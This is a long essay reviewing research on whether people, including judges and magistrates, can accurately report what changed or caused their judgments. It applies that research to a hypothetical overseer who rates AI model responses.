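Psychologists have sometimes tested the reasons people give for moral verdicts by describing a case in which those reasons don't apply. Bortolotti describes the best-known example, a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say that this was wrong, then struggle to say why. They mention the risk of a deformed child or of damage to the relationship, both of which the story rules out, and they keep their verdict when these reasons fail. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He argues that a feeling of disgust produced the verdict and that people look for reasons only when someone asks.

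Bortolotti objects that a person may believe incest breaks a moral rule, whatever its consequences. Someone who says this has given a reason, and it is unfair to call them dumbfounded because they can't produce another.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many participants did have reasons for their judgments. People tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm, and others thought incest wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounded participants were left.

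McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that endorsing a reason someone offers you doesn't show that your verdict is based on it. They counted a reason as genuine only if people also mentioned it unprompted and, in two of their three studies, applied it consistently to other situations. Few people met this standard for reasons about harm, and dumbfounding reappeared. The standard may be too strict, since people apply even their real principles unevenly. But the researchers were right to require more than agreement with a reason on a list, just as Ericsson and Simon are right to distrust questions that can be answered with a yes.

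Dumbfounding is poor evidence about what first produced a verdict. If Ruth's interviewer shows her that the dose is not on every packet and she still accepts the painkiller answer, her verdict does not now depend on the packet argument. That argument may still have changed her mind, since people can keep a conclusion after they stop believing the premise that led them to it.

The more direct evidence for Haidt's account came from experiments such as one by Schnall and colleagues, which Bortolotti also describes. People judged moral cases more severely in a room with a bad smell or a dirty desk and were unaware of the effect. This effect would be a clear example of a hidden cause of moral verdicts if it were reliable, but Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined many such experiments and found only a small average effect, which disappeared once they corrected for researchers' tendency to publish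 positive results.

### Causes people report and causes they miss

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about what caused a judgment when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. For example, if a stranger hits you and walks off, you will know why you dislike him. Ericsson and Simon would add that you must have attended to the cause and still remember it. The table applies these ideas to an overseer, an application that nobody in this research tested.

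| Kind of cause | How well people tend to report it | What it might be for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled feature of the case | Well, and better than paid observers | How much weight she gives to the user's age |
| A thought that she attended to | Well, if somebody asks soon | Rereading section four of the guideline |
| A rule that everyone in the field knows | Well, but an observer may do as well | The ban on personal medical advice |
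| The method of combining features | Better than chance, but often partly wrong | Rejecting an answer for a single fault |
| A hint that left no separate thought | Poorly | A phrase from the assistant that she now takes for her own |
| Position or order | Poorly | Seeing the case after a run of bomb recipes |
| Surroundings, such as noise | Unreliably, in both directions | Being tired at the end of a shift |

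The last row needs careful interpretation, because people may blame their surroundings too readily once somebody mentions them. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% said it had lowered at least one. If the interviewer asks Ruth whether she was tired, she may say yes only because tiredness sounds like a good explanation.

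Delay makes people's explanations less accurate in every row of the table. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations become more stereotyped as people forget what was present when they judged, and Ruth's interviewer may be asking about a case from weeks ago. They also expected people to overlook things that did not happen, since an absence is harder to notice than an event. This could matter a good deal with an assistant that summarises cases. Ruth may remember an argument it made and name it correctly, but she can't remember a fact that its summary left out, even if that fact would have made her reject the answer.

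## Can people say whether, and why, their view has changed?

To say whether and why her view has changed, Ruth has to know what it used to be and what changed it. The log records her March verdict, but she has to rely on memory for how sure she was and which considerations seemed strongest to her then.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

Psychologists test people's memory of their past opinions by recording an opinion, trying to change it, and then asking people what they used to think. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, did this with students' beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. They expected few of the students to have children or know the research, so a good text might change their minds.

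The students first rated their belief from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"), and Wolfe and Williams invited only those with a clear view on either side. Between seven and eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a randomly assigned text of about 1,900 words that argued either for or against their view. They then rated their belief again and tried to repeat the rating they had given at the start of the semester. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 117 students.

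In the table, 1 stands for the firmest version of a student's initial view and 9 for the firmest version of the opposite view.

| Text the student read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Opposing, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Agreeing, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
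| Agreeing, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved 1.79 points towards it. When they recalled their original view, they placed it 1.35 points closer to the text than it had been, about three quarters of the way to their new view. The fraction was the same in the second experiment.

Some of that movement probably did not come from a change of mind. Students who read a text they agreed with also remembered their original view as about 0.4 points milder than it was. Everyone started near one end of the scale, where a faulty memory has more room to err towards the middle than away from it. Subtracting this group's movement from the other group's still leaves recall about two thirds of the way to the new view.

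On average, though, the students stayed on their original side of the midpoint and remembered starting there. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people misjudge how firmly they used to hold a view, but weaker evidence that they would forget having held the opposite view.

Wolfe and Williams also describe an older experiment that used live argument instead of a text. Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their views on bussing children to different schools to achieve racial integration. The students then discussed the subject in small groups. Everyone in a group held the same view except one member, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued strongly for the other side. The students' attitudes shifted towards that person's position. Afterwards, they remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to the ones they had reported.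 Wolfe and Williams cite Bem and McConnell (1970) for the same bias after a change of attitude, and Markus (1986) for the bias in political opinions.

Students who understood the text better, recognising more of its sentences or listing more of its evidence, were no more accurate at remembering their earlier belief. An overseer might likewise remember the assistant's argument in detail and still be wrong about what she thought before reading it.

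The order of the questions does not seem to explain the bias either. The students stated their present belief just before recalling the old one, so they could have used the first answer as a starting point for the second. But Wolfe and Williams later varied the order and found it made no difference.

In some cases there may have been little to remember. Wolfe and Williams suggest that students may have made up a belief on the spot when they answered the first questionnaire. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite Converse's similar finding from opinion research that people's answers to some political questions varied almost randomly over time. If Ruth had no settled opinion about doses when she rejected the painkiller answer in March, she has no earlier view to recall, even though her verdict is in the log.

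### Working out what one must have thought

Wolfe and Williams summarise an explanation of these errors that Ross (1989) proposed. People start from their present attitude and then judge whether it is likely to have changed, using an implicit theory, which is an assumption about which of their characteristics stay the same and which develop. Someone who assumes that her moral views are stable will conclude that she has always held her present ones. Ross thought the students in the bussing experiment had reasoned this way, assuming that their attitudes were stable when the discussion had just changed them.

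The same process can lead people to report a change that never happened. For example, a reviewer might have read a rule the same way for a year but assume that everybody improves with practice. She would start from her present reading, allow for a year of supposed progress, and conclude that she used to misunderstand the rule. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, cite several studies in which people exaggerated favourable changes in their own personality.

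After reading arguments on both sides of a controversial issue, people often report that their attitude has become more extreme. But according to Wolfe and Williams, researchers who compare attitude ratings from before and after the reading tend not to find this change.

When Ruth says she now understands the guideline better, she may be relying on the same assumption, that six months of practice would have changed her standards. If she assumed instead that her standards never change, she might insist that the March rejection was a misclick.

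### Arguments that move with the verdict

Even if Ruth remembers perfectly what she thought in March, she still has to explain why her view changed. She says the packet argument convinced her. That may be so, but people can also find an argument more convincing because they already favor the verdict it supports.

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had students act as judges in an invented libel case. An investor named Smith had posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an internet bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued Smith. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith had acted out of spite and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not.

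Before the students heard about the case, they rated each of these points separately, from −5 to 5, in questions about other people and companies. They rated them again after giving a verdict. Holyoak and Simon scored the answers so that positive numbers favoured Quest. The case was finely balanced, with 26 students deciding for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three quarters of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

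Students who went on to decide for Quest started with an average score of 0.37, which rose to 1.42 after the verdict. Among those who decided for Smith, the average fell from −0.20 to −1.56.

That alone is no surprise, since someone who finds Quest's arguments better ought to decide for Quest. It is harder to explain why opinions on unrelated arguments moved together. At the start, students' opinions about the newspaper comparison were almost uncorrelated with their opinions about spite (0.03). Afterwards the correlation was 0.47, although a man's motives have no bearing on what the internet resembles. Students also found both comparisons mildly apt at first, but by the end they favoured the one that suited their verdict and rejected the other.

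The students might have decided first and then adjusted their views of the arguments to justify the decision. To check, Holyoak and Simon told some students to hold back their verdict until they had heard another judge's ruling in a related case. While they waited, these students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. Their ratings had already moved about as far as they would go. Six of the 30 later changed sides, so not every leaning was a final decision. The students' views of the arguments seem to have shifted while they were still making up their minds.

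Holyoak and Simon call these movements coherence shifts and explain them with a network model. Each argument and possible verdict is a point in the network. Points that fit together strengthen each other and those that conflict weaken each other, with influence running both ways between arguments and verdicts. In their computer simulation, a slight initial dislike of regulating the internet was enough to tip the network towards Smith. Every argument for Smith then grew stronger and every argument for Quest grew weaker.

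Something similar may have happened to the students, because the only earlier opinion that predicted their verdict was the one about regulating the internet. A person who decides this way ends up with several good reasons for her verdict and can't easily tell which of them led her to it.

Chen and Risen's objection to older research on choice also applies here, since the students may already have had a preference that their first ratings failed to show. Another of Holyoak and Simon's experiments is less open to this objection because the researchers influenced the verdict themselves. They gave each of 64 students one of two versions of the case, in which Smith had a history either of constructive criticism or of harming and libelling companies. Of the students who read about the harmful history, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the constructive one.

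Students who read about the bad history also more often thought that Smith's message was unfounded and had caused the company's collapse. This is partly sensible, because people have good reason to distrust a man with a record of libel. His record should make no difference to the newspaper comparison, and the gap between the two groups on that question could have been due to chance. Holyoak and Simon tested whether damage to Smith's credibility could explain the whole pattern, and found that a model in which the influence passed through the verdict fitted better. I expect a skeptical reader would want a sample larger than 64 students before accepting this conclusion.

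Later experiments have found the same kind of shift in simpler choices. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, had people rate snacks for pleasure and nutrition before and after choosing between them, and both ratings moved in favour of the chosen snack. In reply to Chen and Risen, they cite several studies in which ratings moved further when people made their choice after the first round of rating than when they made it after the second.

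Holyoak and Simon also asked students to recall their original ratings of the arguments. A small experiment with a two-week gap was inconclusive. In the experiment with the two versions of Smith, the gap was about half an hour. Students who had decided for Quest had started at −0.10 and recalled 0.16, while those who had decided for Smith had started at −0.34 and recalled −0.81. The difference between the two groups was 0.24 points in the original ratings and 0.97 in the recalled ones, four times as wide. The recalled ratings correlated about equally with the original ratings and the latest ones, so the students seem to have blended the two.

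Coherence shifts also occur when people change sides. In another legal case, described in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, people who switched decisions came to see the facts in a way that fitted their new decision. The packet argument may therefore seem decisive to Ruth now because the assistant's recommendation had already tipped her towards accepting the answer.

*Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, concludes that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions, though their understanding can be inaccurate or incomplete.

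### "More likely" or "less likely"?

Pollsters often ask people how their view has changed without asking what it was before. In 2017, a poll asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Of these voters, 29% said "more likely". Many commentators were appalled, but Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway.

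The poll used a change question, which asks people directly whether, or how, something changed their view. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 of them in American polls from 2017 and 2018. They argue that such questions encourage response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one asked. In an example they borrow from Gal and Rucker, a diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service as terrible if the restaurant asks only about service. A voter asked only how his support has changed may likewise use the answer to show how much he supports the candidate.

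Change questions are also hard to answer. They ask for the sign of Y(1) − Y(0), here a person's view with a piece of information minus her view without it. She has to work out her present view, imagine the other one and compare them, all at once.

Graham and Coppock propose a counterfactual question, which asks what a person's view would have been without a given influence. They first ask for her present view, then ask her to imagine that she did not know a particular piece of information and answer again. They calculate the difference between the two answers themselves. Because her second answer is a guess, they treat this difference as her belief about the information's effect, which may differ from the real effect.

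To find out which question works better, the researchers needed to know how much a piece of information actually changed people's answers. They looked for information that few people had already come across, so that they could show it to some participants, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest. They then compared the results from both kinds of question with the difference between the two groups' answers.

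### The accusation against Tony Cornish

One of Graham and Coppock's examples was Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota who was little known outside his district. Participants read a short description of his career, including his opposition to raising sales taxes. The researchers then compared three randomly chosen groups.

The first group also read that a Democratic colleague had accused Cornish of making inappropriate sexual comments, which he denied. They then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat. The second group read the same text but rated their present support for him before answering that question. A random half of the third group read the accusation. Everyone in this group rated their support on a 7-point scale and then imagined how they would have answered had they been in the other half.

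| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question: less likely to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Change question: no change | 11% | 57% |
| Change question: more likely to support him | 2% | 19% |
| Less likely, when people stated their present view first | 63% | 38% |
| Real average effect, from the experiment | 0.02 points | −2.01 points |
| Average effect according to counterfactual answers | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |

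In the experiment, the accusation lowered support for Cornish by about two points among Republicans and by almost nothing among Democrats. Anyone who relied on the change question would conclude instead that he had lost support mainly among Democrats.

Democrats presumably had little support to withdraw. Some may have been right that they liked him even less, since a person who already gave the lowest rating couldn't show a further drop on the scale. But if 87% had really dropped by a full point, the average effect would have been far below the 0.02 that the experiment found. Most must have changed by less than the scale could measure, or not at all.

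The Republicans' answers are even harder to reconcile with the experiment. Even if each of the 24% who reported a drop had gone from the top of the scale to the bottom, a full six points, the average drop among all the Republicans would have been less than 1.5 points. So some of those who reported no change, or even an increase, had probably lowered their support.

Counterfactual answers were closer to the truth for Republicans, though they captured only about half of the drop. Democrats overstated the effect by about half a point, but this error is uncertain because the experiment's 95% interval for Democrats, −0.61 to 0.65, includes a real drop of 0.49.

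These groups are also small. According to the paper's *Errata*, 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the change question without first stating their present view. The 57% of Republicans who reported no effect were 21 people, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 73%.

### Stating the present view first

If people use a change question to express their present view, giving them another place to express it should reduce the problem. It did for Cornish (fourth row of the table). Democrats reported fewer drops in support and Republicans reported more, which brought both groups' answers closer to the experimental results.

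Across nine topics, people who first stated their current view were 10 percentage points less likely to report any change. According to the *Errata*, the reduction was 13.5 points for Democrats, 7.9 for Republicans and 2.2 for independents. Graham and Coppock suggest that independents may have less need to show which side they are on, though their figure is very imprecise.

The wording of the question made a particularly large difference for a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law. When asked only about change, 70% of Republicans said the list had made them more supportive of the law, compared with 30% when they first stated how much they supported it. The experiment found that the list had only small effects on support in both parties, and these could have been due to chance.

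Stating a view first might also reduce error by making people think more carefully, so response substitution may not be the whole explanation. But a report of change that depends so heavily on the previous question is poor evidence of change. Some error also remained when people stated their view first.

### How much better is the counterfactual question?

Graham and Coppock compared change questions and counterfactual questions with the experimental benchmark for ten pieces of information, separately for Democrats and Republicans. In these 20 comparisons, change questions gave the wrong direction of effect 12 times and counterfactual questions 3 times.

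Twelve errors in 20 is about what guessing would produce. Several of the real effects were close to zero, so chance may have decided whether the experimental estimate was positive or negative. The change question therefore seems uninformative about the direction of an effect, but the result doesn't show that people reliably report the opposite of what happened. Sixteen of the 20 comparisons also come from the same survey of 417 people as the Cornish example, with similarly small groups.

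The original paper states that in all three of the counterfactual question's errors, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one was distinguishable from zero. The *Errata* correct this to two of the three, because the counterfactual estimate for Democrats' view of Cornish (−0.49) was clearly below zero. None of the four corrections in the *Errata* changes the paper's conclusions.

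The score of 3 in 20 makes the counterfactual question look better than it is, however, because the method reuses the answers that make up the benchmark. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who saw some information rate a candidate at 3 on average and those who didn't rate him at 5, so the real effect is −2. Suppose also that nobody knows how they would have rated him in the other situation, so everyone guesses at random, and the guesses average 4. Those who saw the information then appear to have dropped from 4 to 3, and those who didn't appear to expect a drop from 5 to 4. The counterfactual estimate is −1, which has the right sign and half the right size, even though the guesses contain no self-knowledge.

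Real participants were probably not guessing at random. Graham and Coppock also asked 4,034 people how their support for impeaching Donald Trump would have differed if they hadn't known that he withheld military aid to Ukraine. The imagined answers followed the actual ones closely, and 72% of people gave the same answer for both. Still, getting the direction of the difference right is a weak test of whether people can imagine the view they would otherwise have held.

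A stricter test compares people's guesses with the answers of those who were actually in the other position. Graham and Coppock made 40 such comparisons, and in 12 the guesses differed from the real answers by more than chance would explain. The other 28 can't all be counted as successes, because a comparison using a small group can miss a sizeable error. Graham and Coppock conclude that the counterfactual question is better than the change question but sometimes gives wrong answers, and they recommend a randomised experiment wherever one is possible.

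### A conviction that moved few voters

Interviewers usually question people after the influence has had its effect. Graham and Coppock had no benchmark for events that people already knew about, such as the Ukraine affair.

When a New York jury convicted Donald Trump of falsifying business records in May 2024, a large survey was partway through a round of interviews with people who had answered earlier rounds. Researchers could therefore compare Trump supporters interviewed just before the verdict with those interviewed just after.

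Among his earlier supporters, support for him was only 1.5 percentage points higher in interviews after the verdict, a difference that could be chance. Yet when the survey asked whether the conviction had changed how likely they were to vote for him, more than 60% of them said it had made them more likely to. Before the verdict, the survey had asked how people would vote if the jury found him guilty and if it found him not guilty, and about 10% of his supporters said they would vote for him only if he was acquitted.

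The supporters who had said they would desert him did not do so in response to the verdict. Shortly before it, about 66% of them still backed him, compared with 94% of those who had promised to vote for him either way, and the gap did not widen afterwards. The first group had been less reliable supporters all along, and their answers to the counterfactual question seem to have reflected that.

The comparison is an imperfect check on the counterfactual question, which contrasted a conviction with an acquittal. Voters interviewed just before the verdict didn't know which it would be, and some may already have allowed for a conviction. But there was no sign of an effect even among supporters who had not expected him to be convicted. The voters were also predicting a reaction, whereas Ruth would be recalling one, and she might do better or worse.

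Their answers suggest that if Ruth says she would have rejected the painkiller answer without the assistant, she may be expressing, without realising it, that she found the case hard to decide. She may also have identified the assistant's influence correctly.

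## Do legal judges and other trained deciders explain themselves more accurately?

Most people in the experiments so far were students, shoppers or passers-by, and little depended on what they said. Legal judges are trained, are responsible for the outcome and often have to give reasons, so they might explain their verdicts more accurately. Like them, Ruth applies a written rule to one case after another and may have to defend the result.

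### What magistrates said they weighed

Magistrates handle the vast majority of criminal cases in England and Wales. Most are volunteers, and a few are paid lawyers. When a court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether to hold the defendant in custody until the next hearing or release them, with or without conditions such as living at a fixed address. The Bail Act 1976 lists what they should consider, including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and community ties, and the strength of the prosecution's case.

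For her doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) posted booklets of invented cases to magistrates around the country. (Dhami and Ayton (2001) is a journal article with the same title.) The 81 magistrates who completed the booklet had served for an average of 13 years. Each case gave nine facts: the defendant's gender, race, age, previous record and community ties, the offence, the strength of the evidence, the prosecution's request, and the police's bail decision. Dhami combined these so that no fact tended to accompany any other. If serious charges had always come with a request for custody, she could not have told which of the two a magistrate was responding to. Afterwards the magistrates ranked the nine facts by how much each had influenced their decisions.

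Judgement analysis uses many of a person's decisions to work out how much weight she gives each factor. Morris and colleagues also used it to study people choosing homes and films. Dhami fitted three models to each magistrate's decisions on 27 of the cases, counting both conditional bail and custody as "punitive". The first adds up the weighted factors and predicts a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold. The second only counts the factors that point towards a punitive decision. The third, which Dhami calls the Matching Heuristic, checks one factor at a time and predicts a punitive decision as soon as one points that way, so it may use only one factor.

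In one case, the weights that counted for one magistrate were 0.78 for the offence, 0.72 for the prosecution's request, and 0.67 each for the defendant's race and the police's decision. They add up to 2.84, below this magistrate's threshold of 3.52, so the weighted model wrongly predicted unconditional bail. The Matching Heuristic used only the offence and correctly predicted a punitive decision.

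For 75% of the magistrates, the best version of the Matching Heuristic used just one factor. On seven cases Dhami had kept aside, the heuristic predicted 66% of the decisions, compared with 63% for the counting model and 59% for the weighted model.

The magistrates' own rankings of the factors correlated only weakly with the rankings their decisions implied, with an average correlation of 0.09. Of the 61 magistrates whose decisions best fitted a single factor, only 13 had ranked that factor first, when guessing would have produced about 7. As a group, they ranked the factors named in the Bail Act higher than their decisions suggested, and ranked others, such as the defendant's gender or the police's decision, lower.

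Experience did not detectably help. The correlation between years on the bench and the accuracy of the ranking was 0.10, which could be due to chance. The nine paid lawyers did slightly better than the volunteers, but nine people are too few for a useful comparison. Experience may not help partly because magistrates seldom find out whether they were right. If they keep a defendant in custody, nobody learns what he would have done outside. Even perfect feedback would mostly teach them about defendants rather than about what had influenced their own decisions.

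The booklet also repeated seven of the cases with only the defendant's name changed, and 52 of the 81 magistrates decided at least one of them differently the second time. Their confidence averaged 8.3 out of 10 and was unrelated to how consistent they were. In another of Dhami's studies, information sheets about defendants' community ties made magistrates more confident without changing their decisions. An interviewer who asked these magistrates why they had changed a verdict might therefore get a confident explanation for a change that had no particular cause.

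### Is the fitted model a fair judge?

The correlation of 0.09 probably understates how accurately the magistrates explained their decisions. It compares their explanations with fitted models, and some magistrates may have disagreed with their model because the model was wrong. The models predicted only 66% of new decisions. Magistrates made a punitive decision in about 55% of the 27 cases, so predicting one every time would have been only somewhat less accurate. For 57 of the 81 magistrates, the model that best fitted the 27 cases was not the one that best predicted the other seven.

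They may also have known more than they said. Dhami treats the rankings as what a magistrate is willing and able to tell others, not as a measure of self-knowledge. The chairman of one bench wrote to her that he was worried to see race among the factors and hoped she wasn't trying to prove that white defendants get bail more often. A magistrate who suspected this would have a reason to rank race last, whether or not it influenced his decisions.

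Researchers have used judgement analysis in medicine, education, social work and accounting. According to Dhami's review, people usually say that they use more factors, and weight them more evenly, than models fitted to their decisions suggest. She describes a study by Sensibaugh and Allgeier in which nine juvenile court judges in Ohio decided whether pregnant teenagers were mature enough to make their own decision about an abortion. The judges reported giving six factors equal weight, but only two to four of them mattered in the models. However, the models explained just 25% to 56% of the variation in the judges' answers, so influences that the researchers had not modelled could account for much of the rest.

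People may also remember every factor they looked at, although only a few made a difference to the decision. Quite different weights can also produce the same decisions. Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking people for their weights and found that the stated weights predicted people's judgments about as well as weights fitted to those judgments, especially when there were only three factors. Reilly and Doherty found that people were quite good at picking out their own set of weights from a collection that included other people's. Perhaps people can recognise how they decide more easily than they can put it into numbers.

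The people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' studies reported how they weighed different features far more accurately than the magistrates did. This doesn't mean that training makes self-knowledge worse, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The home choosers made 100 choices instead of 27, which gives a better estimate of their real weights. Also, an Act of Parliament set out what the magistrates were supposed to consider, while the home choosers had no such rules.

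### Real defendants

Dhami and a second observer also recorded 342 hearings in two courts. The Matching Heuristic predicted 92% of new decisions in the first court, typically from the prosecution's request, the previous court's decision and the police's decision. It predicted about 86% of new decisions in the second, typically from a previous conviction for a similar offence, the police's decision and the previous court's decision.

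About half of the magistrates in these courts answered a questionnaire about what mattered to them, and they mostly named factors from the Bail Act. None of them mentioned the police's decision. In the first court, only two mentioned the prosecution's request, which came first in the model of that court's decisions. But nine magistrates in the second court did name the first factor in their court's model, previous convictions.

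*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, a later article about bail decisions in two courts, describes the judges as "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. But a magistrate who agrees with the prosecutor hasn't necessarily deferred, and may well have reached the same conclusion by weighing the offence and the defendant's record. Against this, the article reports that the earlier decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case, although Dhami's thesis found that the police's decision was related to the defendant's record. The invented cases are better evidence, because in them the prosecution's request was unrelated to everything else. The request still appeared in the models of 20% of the magistrates, so some of them do seem to have deferred.

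These hearings also give some idea of how magistrates in a busy court meet a duty to give reasons. They gave reasons aloud in 20% of cases in one court and 13% in the other. Most of these reasons were already listed on the bail form, so a magistrate could choose one without asking what had influenced the decision.

### Evidence that judges had ruled out

An experimenter can avoid the doubts about fitted models by deciding who is exposed to an influence. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) asked American judges at training conferences to decide cases from short descriptions. Some judges received versions that included information the law forbids a judge to use.

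In one case, the judges had to set damages for the pain and suffering of a schoolteacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. Some read that his lawyer had demanded either $175,000 or $10 million in pretrial settlement talks, along with a reminder that such talks are not admissible evidence.

In another case, a consultant claimed that over breakfast a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges read part of a taped conversation in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for one. Two thirds of them ruled that legal privilege protected the tape, so they could not use it. The third case was a sexual assault trial. Some judges read testimony about the woman's sexual history, and most of them then excluded it.

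| Forbidden information | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for $175,000 | Average award of $1,396,000 | Average award of $612,000 |
| Demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | Average award of $2,210,000 |
| The consultant's taped admission | 56% decided for him | 29% decided for him |
| The woman's sexual history | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |

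A few very large awards exaggerate the differences in the first two rows. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one. The last two rows leave out the judges who chose to admit the evidence, so the two groups being compared are no longer strictly random. The exclusion probably doesn't explain the result, because judges who thought the woman's history relevant enough to admit were presumably readier to acquit, and leaving them out should have raised the conviction rate among the rest.

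Years on the bench made no detectable difference to how much the tape or the sexual history affected judges. Judges did ignore some evidence, such as a confession the police obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer. Wistrich and colleagues warn that judges may not be able to tell which kinds of evidence they can reliably ignore.

A settlement demand might at least indicate how badly the teacher had suffered, but random numbers can also influence legal decisions. In the experiments reported in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), experienced legal professionals chose sentences closer to a suggested one even when they knew that it was random, and even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice. A later analysis of how suggested figures affect legal decisions, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have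 undesirable consequences*, found a similar pattern, with somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones.

Wistrich and colleagues asked only for rulings in the three cases in the table, so the results show that judges failed to ignore the forbidden information but don't show that they would have denied its influence. Some judges who read the tape wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one drew an extra box marked "recuse self" and ticked it. These judges evidently expected the tape to affect them, but a colleague who knew what was on it would have expected the same, so it's not clear that they had noticed anything in their own thinking.

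A judge who has excluded the tape can't cite it in his judgment, so he would have to give some other reason for deciding against the consultant, for instance that the waitress who served the breakfast only thought she had overheard a conversation about credit. He might sincerely believe this, because once the tape had persuaded him, the waitress may have seemed less reliable, as the arguments for the losing side did to Holyoak and Simon's students. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges should perhaps withdraw even when they don't sense any influence, a precaution that wouldn't depend on self-knowledge.

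### Reasons for removing a juror

American courts hold something very like Ruth's interview during jury selection. Each side may remove some prospective jurors without explanation, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court has forbidden lawyers to remove anyone because of race. A lawyer accused of doing so must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

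Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested how much such reasons reveal. Participants considered two prospective jurors, one familiar with police misconduct and the other sceptical about statistics. Either trait could worry a prosecutor. The researchers varied which juror was Black, and this affected whom participants removed. *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, a law journal article describing the results, reports that participants rarely mentioned race and that 96% gave one of the two neutral traits as their most important reason. Sommers and Norton concluded that people are "loath to admit to the influence of race" even when they don't know about the Supreme Court's rule.

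These reasons may all have been true. The juror really was familiar with police misconduct, and many participants may have removed him for that. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 people in 100 remove him when he is Black and 50 when he is white. If being Black never counts in his favour, race made the difference for 20 of the 70, or 29%. Suppose also that 67 of the 70 give a neutral reason, about the proportion Sommers and Norton found. Even if race made the difference for all three of the others, it also did so for 17 of these 67. Hearing a neutral reason would therefore lower the chance that race made the difference only from 29% to 25%.

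The experiment doesn't show whether people were hiding the influence of race or were unaware of it. A court that wants to prevent discrimination has the same problem either way. The distinction matters more to Ruth's interviewer. He can promise her that she won't get into trouble for admitting she followed the assistant, but no promise will help her report an influence she never noticed.

### What a public reason is good for

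A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the decision. If a magistrate refuses bail because the defendant has no fixed address, the defendant can show the court a tenancy agreement. If a lawyer says she removed a Black juror for knowing about police misconduct, the judge can check whether she kept a white juror who knew just as much. If she did, the judge may reject her explanation without working out what she was thinking.

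Appeals rely on the same kind of check. A higher court can examine whether the reasons in a judgment support the ruling and whether the law allows them, but it can't tell from a well-argued judgment that an excluded tape influenced the judge. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count from 1990, when American federal district courts held about 20,000 trials a year and appeal courts overturned only 30 verdicts because a judge had wrongly admitted or excluded evidence. Some mistakes don't lead to a reversal because they make no difference to the outcome, but the figure gives little reason to think that appeals often catch judges who were influenced by evidence they had correctly excluded.

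Having to give a reason can also prevent some bad decisions. A magistrate who dislikes a defendant's tattoos has to find a legal ground for keeping him in custody, and there may not be one. This works only if the rules leave some decisions without a plausible justification. In the juror experiment there was a good reason for removing either person, so having to give one didn't rule out either choice. An overseer applying a vague guideline is in much the same position, since she can find a decent argument both for accepting an answer and for rejecting it.

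Ruth's packet argument is at least specific enough to check. Her interviewer can look at a packet and ask the people who wrote the guideline whether they meant to allow information printed on one. By the same reasoning, she should accept the printed dose of a common hay fever tablet, but she would need a different argument for an injected drug that only hospitals give. If her later verdicts are consistent with this argument, her employer can predict how she will judge similar answers and decide whether he wants the chatbot to learn from them. He can do all this without knowing whether she got the argument from the guideline or from the assistant.

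## Do people who judge AI outputs know what moved them?

Ruth's employer may still want to know whether the packet argument came from the assistant, because an assistant that can persuade one overseer may be able to persuade the others. The experiments on judges and magistrates are little help with this, since none involved AI. Some more relevant experiments gave people the same kind of work as Ruth's, and others exposed people to an AI system's influence and then asked whether they had noticed it.

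### Justifying the response they rejected

Wu adapted the card trick with faces to the task that produces much of the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fifty paid participants, recruited through the research website Prolific, each read 20 short conversations and picked the better of two possible AI responses to each. For ten of the choices, Wu then showed them a single response on a new page, told them it was the one they had picked, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. The page had no label and didn't show the other response.

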